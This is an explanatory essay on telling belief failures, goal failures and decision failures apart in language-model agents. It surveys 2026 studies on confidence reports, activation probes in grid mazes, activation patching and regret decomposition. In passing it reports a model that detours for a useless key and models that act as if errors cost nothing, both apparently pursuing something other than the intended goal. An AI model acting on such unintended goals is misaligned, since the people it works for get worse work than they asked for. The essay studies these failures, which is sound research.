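To check the scale of the reported probabilities, the researchers told the models what to value. In one prompt, they instructed the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, they made a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and in a third they offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. All three imply a threshold of 20 percent. Of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds, and the weaker Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B strayed further. Models often acted only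 at a higher probability when the same choice was framed as a bet.

A weaker model's reports can therefore rank cases correctly without giving probabilities that researchers can use in an expected-value calculation. The courier should read the notice board at a confidence of 0.8 but not at 0.95, so researchers can't tell from a correct ranking alone whether skipping the board was a mistake.

A model may not act on the uncertainty it reports, even when the report is accurate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as though errors carry almost no penalty, even when the penalties are severe. Yamin and colleagues' tests could miss this fault because they allow the model to have any goal, including one that ignores the penalty.

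### Beliefs that survive contrary observations

An agent working through a long task has to revise its beliefs as it goes. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes searching for one.

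To measure what an agent believes at some point in a task, Wang and colleagues add a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They take the model's score for "yes" as the first word of its answer and subtract its score for "no". To remove any general bias towards one answer, they subtract the same difference for the question asked without a history. They then reverse the sign if the true answer is "no". They call the result the True Belief Value, and a positive value means that the belief is correct.

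Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's written reasoning ignored something it had just observed. Some agents had learned from expert examples and others from rewards. Before the agent's previous action, the measured belief was close to neutral. After the action, but before the agent saw the result, it became strongly wrong. The observation then moved the belief slightly towards the truth, but on average it stayed wrong. The researchers call this "belief inertia". A long history doesn't explain it, because 95 percent of the cases persisted when they kept only the two most recent turns.

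To check that the answers were reliable, Wang and colleagues compared them with the agent's next written thought in 100 cases. The two agreed 96 percent of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92 percent when it implied "yes". This links the answers to the agent's stated reasoning, but not directly to its actions. Because the answers match that reasoning, and Wang and colleagues had picked cases in which the reasoning ignored the observation, the final wrong belief is unsurprising. The finding that the error appeared before the observation arrived is more informative.

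The correction for bias can also be misleading. Suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 1.5 with the history and by 2 without it. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.5, so the method classifies the agent as leaning towards "no", even though the agent would answer "yes".

An intervention provides stronger evidence about behaviour. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the history, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents completed more tasks. Evidently, the agents could pursue the intended goal once they took the facts into account. In the terms used for Jill and her drugs, these look like belief failures in which the agent misread its evidence. But the description may also have worked as a hint by pointing out which facts mattered.

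### How a question can create its own answer

A language model works out its answer from the text in front of it, including the question. Suppose the courier has a correct map in its history but turns west without using it. When researchers ask where the addressee is, the courier may consult the map for the first time and answer "east". They would then look for a fault in its goal or its decision-making, even though the map played no part in its choice. The sufficiency test wouldn't reveal this error, because it only checks whether the agent knows more than it reports.

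Writing out beliefs can also change what an agent does. Wang and colleagues had agents predict the result of each action, compare it with what they saw, and write down an updated belief before acting again. In a simulated science laboratory, DeepSeek V3.2 completed 47 percent of familiar tasks when prompted to act without other reasoning and 55 percent when it wrote out its beliefs. Researchers who want the belief behind the original choice therefore have to ask for it in a separate copy of the conversation and discard the answer before the task continues.

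A separate copy still doesn't guarantee that there is a stored belief to report. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, what the secret was. GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with objects, and at least once in every game. The researchers had turned off random sampling for this model, so its answers probably changed because the conversation had changed. The other models, all from 2025, also changed their answers in nearly every game. Beliefs about an environment may be more stable, because the agent's history often contains the relevant facts, whereas nothing in the game recorded the secret choice.

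Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how a question changes a model's activations. They trained probes for four mood-like states, including happiness and interest, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate its state shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of its last response. Among the model-state pairs with a clear positive link, readings taken after the question explained 13.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.0 percent for readings taken before it. The study shows that a report can reflect a state that the question helped to produce, though beliefs about an environment may behave differently.

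The belief a model reports also depends on the reasoning that precedes the report. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking in a new conversation prevents the report from influencing the action, but the model may reason its way to a different belief there. Wilder asks in a blog post whether such beliefs belong to the underlying model, to the model with a particular prompt, or to the model with a whole conversation behind it. Diagnosing a particular action requires the belief the model had at the point in the conversation where it acted.

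A report may also reflect a choice that the model is already inclined to make. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, ratings on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference between the two prediction scores was 0.13, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference was only 0.02 for confidence calculated from the probabilities the models gave to each answer option.

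If the courier reports 0.8 for "west" because it is already inclined to go west, its choice will look subjectively optimal whatever its goal. Researchers could then mistake a goal failure for a belief failure. They need evidence about the belief that doesn't depend on the model's report. This is one reason to compare reports with probes, as Okcu and colleagues do in grid worlds.

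## Reading beliefs from activations and planning on them

Researchers can decode a model's beliefs from its activations instead of relying on its reports. Arghal and colleagues did this to find out how many of a language model's mistakes in grid mazes would have been good moves in the maze as the model seemed to represent it.

### The procedure

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. Its weights are public, so outside researchers can record its activations. The model had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell. For each move, the test works as follows:

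1. Show the model the current grid, let it reason, and have it choose up, down, left or right.
2. Record its activations at the end of the prompt, before it starts to reason, and again at the end of its reasoning, just before it names a move.
3. For each cell, give a probe the activations and the cell's coordinates. The probe returns the probabilities that the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A fifth label, "padding", covers positions outside the smaller grids.
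4. Label each cell with its most probable content. Arghal and colleagues call the result a cognitive map, borrowing a term from Edward Tolman's work on navigation in rats.
5. Put the agent in the cell where the probe thinks it most likely to be, and do the same for the goal. Then use a planner, a program that searches for shortest paths, to find the best moves on this map and on the true grid.
6. Check whether the model's move is among the best on each.

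The main comparison uses the map from before the reasoning. Its central measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (moves optimal on the decoded map but not on the true grid) / (all moves not optimal on the true grid).

A high rate suggests that many mistakes were belief failures. The reverse recovery rate is how often a move that is suboptimal on the decoded map is optimal on the true grid.

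### One move worked by hand

In the grid below, # is a wall, _ is open floor, A is the agent and G is the goal. The probe has missed one wall, at the left end of the middle row.

```
True grid          Decoded map
# # # # # #        # # # # # #
# _ G _ _ #        # _ G _ _ #
# # # # _ #        # _ # # _ #
# _ A _ _ #        # _ A _ _ #
# # # # # #        # # # # # #
```

On the true grid, the only route goes right, up through the gap and back along the top row, which takes six steps. On the decoded map, the agent can go left and reach the goal in four. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is and wastes a step.

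| First move | Steps to the goal on the true grid | Steps to the goal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | **4** |
| Right | **6** | 6 |
| Up or down | 7 | 5 |

If the model goes left, its move is wrong on the true grid but optimal on the decoded map, so it counts toward the recovery rate. If it goes right, the move counts toward the reverse recovery rate. Going up or down is a mistake on both maps, so the decoded map does not explain it.

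A false belief can explain a move to the left only if the model itself failed to represent the wall. Arghal and colleagues trained the probe to predict the true contents of each cell, so an error in the map may reflect a false belief or just a poor reading of the activations. The model could also have gone left because it had a goal in the bottom-left corner, and the test would still count the move as recovered.

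### The model's mistakes

Arghal and colleagues used square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells and six wall densities from 0, an open room, to 1, a maze with no loops. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. They capped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path because the model sometimes got stuck going back and forth. They set its reasoning effort to "low" because with more effort it failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids within 10,000 tokens (small units of text).

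The model chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms, but a third of its moves in the densest mazes were suboptimal. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so a fixed habit such as preferring to go up probably does not explain most of its mistakes.

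### How accurate the maps are

Earlier research on the board game Othello used similar probes. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that a network trained only to predict Othello moves had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe could read this representation.

The main probe in the maze study, a small neural network with one hidden layer, labelled about 70 percent of cells correctly. At size 11 it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model seems to encode the grid non-linearly. Their conference poster has slightly different figures, with the linear probe at 31.6 percent for size 11 and 39.1 percent for size 15.

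The design of the linear probe makes this conclusion doubtful. For each label c, such a probe computes a score

score(c) = w(c) · h + α(c) · x + β(c) · y + k(c),

where h is the list of activations, x and y are the cell's coordinates, and the other terms are learned constants. The activations add the same amount to a label's score in every cell. As a result, the probe can only divide a grid into at most five regions with straight borders, one for each label, and the slopes of those borders are the same for every grid. It cannot draw scattered walls, however simply the model encodes them. A linear probe with separate weights for each cell would be a fairer test.

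Even the better maps are imprecise. The non-linear probe found the true goal cell 83 to 99 percent of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many neighbouring cells as the goal. According to the poster, only 7 percent of the cells it labelled as the goal on 15 × 15 grids were correct. Since it found 87 percent of the true goals there, it must have labelled about 12 cells per grid as the goal.

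Keeping only the most probable cell removes the duplicates but often picks the wrong one. At size 15, the most probable position was exactly right 40 percent of the time for the agent and 20 percent for the goal, though on average it was less than two steps from the true position. An error of that size matters little in an open room, where the same moves usually lead towards both cells, but in a maze a wall can separate two neighbouring cells so that getting from one to the other takes many moves.

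### Moves that fit the map and moves that fit the grid

Averaged over the five grid sizes with equal weight, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and the recovery rate was 57.9 percent. In the table, the rows for size average over all densities, and the rows for density average over all sizes.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery rate |
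|---|---|---|---|
| Size 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| Size 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| Size 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| Size 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| Size 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

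Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations account for a substantial share of the failures, and that these failures therefore do not show a lack of goal-directedness. But the recovery rate is lowest where the model makes the most mistakes. The map justified most of the wrong moves at density 0.2, where only 5.5 percent of moves were wrong, but just over a third of them at density 1, where 33.4 percent were wrong.

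The model's moves also fit the true grid better than the decoded map in every row except density 0.4. If the model had planned on the decoded maps, its moves should have fit those maps better than the true grid. In open rooms, it would have gone wrong about one time in twenty, but it never did.

On the largest grids, size 15, 787 of 1,000 moves were optimal on the true grid and 213 were not. A recovery rate of 60.1 percent means that about 128 of those 213 fit the decoded map. Since 785 moves fit the map in total, about 657 fit both the map and the true grid, and about 85 fit neither. The two kinds of mismatch were about equally common, with about 128 moves fitting only the map and about 130 fitting only the true grid.

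| | Optimal on the decoded map | Not optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the true grid | 657 | 130 |
| Not optimal on the true grid | 128 | 85 |

On the decoded map, 128 moves that look wrong on the true grid look right, but 130 correct moves look wrong. These counts give a reverse recovery rate of 130/215, or about 60 percent. Arghal and colleagues report 61.1 percent for grids of size 15 and 86.6 percent for size 7. The rate falls from 100 percent in open rooms to 60.9 percent in the densest mazes. They attribute the decline to the model's growing uncertainty about more complex grids.

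They have a similar explanation for the poor fit of the decoded map. The planner chooses one cell for the agent and one for the goal, which discards the uncertainty in the probe's output, and the model may be acting on a spread of possible positions. When they accepted moves that were optimal for any of the top 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps fit the model's moves better than the true grid did, though a longer list also makes almost any move more likely to count as optimal. The recovery rate of 57.9 percent also means little until researchers know how often the same mistakes would be optimal on an unrelated wrong map.

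*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) runs a similar test on repeated games but keeps the model's uncertainty. It decodes the model's beliefs about its opponent's next move as a set of probabilities, then finds the reply with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. The models' actual moves earned less than these replies would have, so false beliefs alone cannot explain the poor play in that setting.

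### Reasoning comes between the map and the move

The main comparison uses a map read before the model reasons and a move made afterward, so the model may have corrected its picture of the grid in between. In the worked example, it could start with a map that lacks the wall, then notice the wall while tracing the route to the left. Going right would then be optimal under its final belief, but the test would count the move as a departure from its belief.

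Using the later activations doesn't solve this problem, because they contain less of the map. The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent after it. The probe's success fell from 85 to 55 percent at finding the agent's cell and from 83 to 56 percent at finding the goal, but stayed at 68 percent for walls. Okcu and colleagues also found that the decoded location became less precise after reasoning.

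Information about the next move became easier to read after the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 percent from activations after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The activations before reasoning worked better for sequences of five or more moves, but even with those, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3 percent of the time.

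Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of a move. This makes it hard to choose when to measure the belief. Early activations encode more of the layout but may be out of date by the time the model moves, while late ones may mainly reflect a decision it has already made.

### Editing the activations

If a decoded map shows the belief behind a move, changing that belief inside the model should change the move. Arghal and colleagues tested this with activation patching, in which they ran the model on one 7 × 7 grid while overwriting some of its activations with those from a run on another. The two grids differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They had no optimal move in common, and the model moved correctly on both.

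They made these edits at four places: all the text of the grid, only the cells that differed, the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning. Editing one layer at a time changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs. Editing all layers changed the move, but only when the edits covered the text of the grid or the point just before the model gave its answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model chose that move in all 144 runs, so the edits did not simply disrupt the model.

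The successful edits do not show that the model uses the decoded map. Replacing the activations for the text of the grid at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing activations just before the answer may only transfer the other answer. The failed edits are more relevant because some of them overwrote layer 15 at the end of the prompt, where the main probe reads its map, and this had no effect on the move.

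The map in that layer could still affect the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues think the model spreads the relevant information over many layers, so the others can compensate for a change in one. But the edits give no evidence that the decoded map guides the moves, and Arghal and colleagues say the causal link has yet to be established.

### The useless key

In another set of experiments, Arghal and colleagues added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always collected the key and reached the goal, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

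This may be a goal failure. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of the goal in its instructions. A map of agent, goal, walls and open floor cannot show such a motive. Even with a perfectly accurate map, the planner would count a detour to the key as an unexplained mistake. If errors in the map happened to make the detour look optimal, the test would classify it as a belief failure.

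The evidence for an attraction to keys is suggestive but limited. Only about 3 percent of the model's moves in this experiment were suboptimal, so the 75 percent is based on relatively few moves. Every step on a grid takes the agent either closer to the key or further away, so even an agent that ignored the key might make around half of its wrong moves towards it.

In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key present and 75.5 percent without it. Both paths were optimal, so a test that counts only suboptimal moves would miss the model's preference for the path with the key.

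A false belief could also explain the detours. In the prompt, Arghal and colleagues told the model that the grid might include doors and that it must pick up a key before it could open one. A model that wrongly expected a door would have a good reason to fetch the key. As with the courier, researchers could test this by changing what the model knows, here by telling it that there are no doors.

### A false belief about a visible grid

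A model can have a false belief about a maze even when the whole maze is in its prompt. By the evidence standard, the model has no excuse, because the prompt settles the position of every wall, so the best move on the evidence is always the best move on the true grid. Any false belief must come from misreading the prompt, as Jill misread her evidence about the three drugs.

The model already has all the information, so giving it more would not correct such a belief. A clearer format for the grid, more time to reason, or training in reading grids might help.

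An inaccurate map decoded from a language model's activations may be an incomplete summary of the grid rather than a false belief, because the model can refer back to the text of the grid at any point in its reasoning. At the end of the prompt, its activations may encode only roughly where the goal is, and it may look up the walls when it needs them. Comparing the model's moves with the decoded map would then do little to explain why a particular move went wrong.

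### Hidden grids

False beliefs have a clearer meaning when the agent can see only part of the grid. Arghal and colleagues also tested the model in a grid covered in fog, where it could see up to three cells away and walls blocked its view. Cells stayed visible once the model had seen them, and the prompt included its past moves.

GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. Neither more reasoning effort nor showing the model its earlier reasoning helped. Its reasoning was almost entirely about its next step and hardly ever about what it had already tried. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had the same problems except for running into walls. Arghal and colleagues could not tell whether such behaviour came from a lack of ability or of goal-directedness, so they returned to fully visible grids. On these grids, the model also did not need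 to remember, explore or update its beliefs, each of which could have caused mistakes of its own.

Other models have done better on hidden grids. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, used 19 × 21 grids in which the model knew where the goal was but saw only the cells it had already uncovered and a 5 × 5 window around itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every run on all three layouts, though their routes were usually longer than the shortest path. GPT-5 averaged 48 steps on the layout with an S-shaped channel, where the shortest path was 25.

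Some of that excess was unavoidable, because knowing the shortest path required seeing the whole grid. Sandfuchs and colleagues showed the models only the current and previous maps, because longer histories had led to confusion and loops. Arghal and colleagues included the full conversation, which may have contributed to their models' difficulties.

Keeping track of past moves was still hard for some models in mid-2026. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tested models on small mazes they could not see. The models got feedback such as a message that a wall was in the way, and rivers and pits moved the player to places it had to work out. In a few runs on 5 × 4 mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and 60 percent when it wrote notes before each move. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 40 to 70 percent with notes. Potapov infers that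 the models did not build up the same information internally without notes, though writing notes may also have helped by giving them more time to think.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave models a standard memory test for rodents, which requires collecting food from four arms of an eight-armed maze without entering any arm twice. The best open-weight model succeeded in 10 percent of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all of them.

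The latest models can explore much larger environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an agent must explore, model the environment, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched in 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between calls. By November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7 percent.

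Potapov objects that many games of this kind hide their rules but little of their current state. MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms, tests exploration better. *Schema* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra visited 139 of the rooms and collected 33 of the 100 gems. The 50 best human players visited a median of 53.5 percent of the rooms, or about 137, and collected a median of 29 gems.

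In that experiment, the model wrote a program describing how the world worked, checked it against everything it had observed, and used it to plan. In one ice maze, it found a 38-move route this way, and every move had the predicted result. Because such a program is written out, researchers could run a planner on it without a probe. They would still have to check that the agent acts on the program and not on something the program leaves out.

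Models' poor ability is therefore no longer a general reason to avoid testing them under partial observability. But the best models are closed, so outside researchers usually cannot read their activations, and research with probes still relies on weaker models. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-OSS-20B, testing it on 5 × 5 grids where it could see only the four neighbouring cells. Each prompt listed everything the model had discovered so far. It reached the goal in 54.6 percent of runs and went back and forth between the same moves in 32.5 percent.

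A linear probe with separate outputs for each cell classified cells as free, blocked or not yet seen with 96.3 percent accuracy. These grids were smaller and the prompt listed the known cells, but the result shows that a linear probe can read a map from this model's activations. The loops are therefore unlikely to come from a general failure to represent what the model had seen. In 37.5 percent of the situations Luo and colleagues tested, another probe identified the best move from the model's activations while the model itself ranked a worse move higher.

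## When belief and goal seem right and the action is still wrong

Sometimes a model takes the wrong action even though its activations contain the information it needs and its goal seems right. The fault then appears to lie in the step from belief and goal to action. Such a decision failure is hard to establish because researchers need good estimates of both the belief and the goal to show that neither favoured the action. Okcu and colleagues tried to do this in October 2026 with a calculation that separates the loss caused by a poor decision from the loss caused by not knowing enough.

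### Splitting the regret

Suppose the courier believes there is a 0.6 probability that the addressee is in the west, but goes east. Given that belief, the expected value of going west is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and that of going east is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the courier could learn the addressee's location before choosing, it would always earn 10, which is 6 points more than it can expect from going east. Its poor decision accounts for 2 of those 6 points, because going west was the best it could do without more information, and its uncertainty accounts for the other 4.

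In general, let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s, and let g(s, a) be the value to the agent of the state that action a leads to from s. The expected local regret Δ compares the chosen action a with the best action in each possible state, then averages over the belief:

Δ = Σ b(s) · [ max over a′ of g(s, a′) ] − Σ b(s) · g(s, a).

In the first sum, the best action a′ can differ from state to state. An agent that doesn't know the state has to settle on one action, and the highest expected value it can get that way is

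M = max over a′ of Σ b(s) · g(s, a′).

Adding and subtracting M splits the regret into two parts:

Δ = { M − Σ b(s) · g(s, a) } + { Σ b(s) · [ max over a′ of g(s, a′) ] − M } = R + I.

R, the belief-action gap, is how much lower the chosen action's expected value is than that of the best single action under the belief. I, the expected value of perfect state information, is how much the agent would gain on average by learning the state before choosing. Neither can be negative. For the courier, M is 6, so R = 6 − 4 = 2, I = 10 − 6 = 4, and Δ = 2 + 4 = 6.

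| Probability on "west" | Action | Expected local regret Δ | Belief-action gap R | Value of perfect information I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | East | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | West | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | East | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | West | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The quantity I depends on the belief but not on the action. It is also the most points the courier should give up to learn where the addressee is. At a belief of 0.9, I equals 1 point, which is what the courier loses by reading the notice board, so reading stops being worthwhile at that confidence.

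R does not depend on where the addressee really is. If the addressee is in the east, the courier that goes east with a belief of 0.6 delivers the parcel and still has a gap of 2 points. The calculation also leaves out the value of what an action might reveal, so it could count a sensible trip to the notice board as a mistake. This is a smaller problem in the grids that Okcu and colleagues used, where the model could see everything.

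### Inferring the model's values from its moves

Okcu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on a 9 × 9 grid where it had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach the goal. Before each move, the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its past moves. They collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions and trained probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then combined the results into one probability distribution over the 142 possible states.

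They also needed values for those states. They could have used the intended goal, as Arghal and colleagues did, but regret by the intended goal cannot separate a goal failure from a decision failure. Okcu and colleagues therefore estimated the model's own values with inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the model chooses action a in state s with probability

exp( g(s, a) ) / Σ exp( g(s, a′) ),

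where the sum runs over the four possible moves. Moves to more valuable states are therefore more likely but not certain. The value of each state was a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, and the researchers chose the weights that best predicted the model's moves. They fitted one set of values to moves that the model made straight from the prompt and another to moves it made after reasoning.

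This method is circular, because the researchers infer the values from the moves and then use those values to judge the moves. If a steering fault always pulled the courier west, they would mistake the pull for part of its goal. If the values predict every move, then every move leads to the most valuable neighbouring state. The gap is then zero whenever the agent knows its state, however foolish its moves are.

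The inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. In states held out from the fitting, the values predicted 29.2 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after it. Random guessing would get 25 percent. The moves without reasoning also favoured some directions, so always guessing the most common one would have done better than 25 percent. When the values fail to predict most of the moves, a move that doesn't match them may mean that the model acted against its preferences, or that the researchers have its preferences wrong.

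Okcu and colleagues also fitted values to the moves of a perfect planner, using the same activations. In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, this raised the accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. They conclude that the activations order good and bad moves more clearly than the model's behaviour does. But part of the difference comes from how the moves were produced. A planner's moves all follow from the distances to the goal, so one set of values can reproduce them. The model's moves included some random sampling and may not follow from any single set of values.

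### A smaller gap and a vaguer belief

After reasoning, the belief-action gap was smaller, but the decoded belief was less certain. Entropy in the table measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over the possible states.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected local regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
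| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap also narrowed from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both times, and from 0.316 to 0.199 in states the probes had not seen in training. But the probe's accuracy fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent for the model's exact position, and from 95.5 to 60.8 percent for its position to within one step. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

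A vaguer reading of the belief could produce the same pattern even if the model's decisions did not improve. Between the two rows of the courier's table where it goes east, the probability on "west" drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Δ falls from 9 to 6, R falls from 8 to 2, and I rises from 1 to 4, although the courier makes the same wrong turn in both. If the model represented its position just as well after reasoning but the probe could no longer read it clearly, R would tend to fall in the same way.

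The two sets of values are another reason for caution. The values fitted after reasoning predicted the moves better, which would lower R even if the model's actions followed its beliefs no more closely. The two sets also need not share a common scale, so a difference of 0.2 has no clear meaning. The share of regret that comes from R avoids the problem of scale, and it fell from 69 to 46 percent, but a vaguer belief also lowers that share. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

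### Walking into a wall it can describe

In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall, even though it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way when Okcu and colleagues asked about the same grid in a separate query. No preference over squares explains these moves well, because walking into a wall leaves the model where it was and wastes a step. These moves are therefore good candidates for decision failures.

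Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the question may have prompted the model to look up the wall. That prompting may also explain why the model's reports about neighbouring walls were more accurate than the probes in a comparison of 15 states. The reports were correct every time, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73 to 100 percent, depending on the direction.

### When the model settles on a move

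To find out when the model settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose immediately. They defined commitment as the first point after which the preferred move never changed.

The model settled on its final move at a median of 49 percent of the way through its reasoning. The average probability of that move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a sentence announcing the choice, the model had almost always settled on its move before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Commitment can only be identified in hindsight, because even when the model gave its final move a probability above 0.9, it changed its preference at some later point in 8.9 percent of cases.

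On average, the model changed its preferred move six times before committing. If it were correcting its understanding of the grid, its reported beliefs should have changed at the same moments. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked it six questions at each step: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers remained correct.

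Given these results, false beliefs about the model's immediate surroundings probably didn't cause most of the changes. The results are much weaker evidence about its beliefs about more distant parts of the grid. A model that misjudged where a corridor led could switch from a good move to a bad one and still answer all six questions correctly. The model could also change its mind because it had worked out a few more steps of a route, without learning anything new about the grid.

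### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues next tried to change the model's decisions. They took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the other decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they attached, and gave its original move for that prompt 0.13 to 0.17.

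When the researchers added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model often switched. It always switched when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning because a decoder could predict from them how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations at those 12 tokens produced it in 20.8 percent of cases in the best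 layer they tried.

The contrast shows that researchers can read information from a model's activations without being able to control the model by editing them. It does not show that the model ignored its beliefs, because neither kind of edit changed only a belief about the grid. The added sentence named a move, and the decoder measured how decided the model was rather than where it thought the walls were. A more direct test would add a false sentence about a wall and let the model work out the move.

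### Games against a hidden strategy

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu, avoids the circular estimate of values by using games whose prompts state the payoffs. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B on three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and a table gives the points for every combination. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer from past rounds.
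- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one secret card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as the opponent's probabilities or secret card, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for it, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each word. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since they were trained on many games with the correct answers, while the models answered without such training.

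In the matrix games, the researchers then calculated the best response to the model's decoded belief. This response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's own play closed only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal payoffs. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap.

The 95 percent figure counts games with even a tiny improvement, and a model that gives even a little probability to the worse action will usually lose something. But the conclusion held when the researchers used only the model's most probable action. It also held when they replaced the decoded beliefs with the beliefs the models reported.

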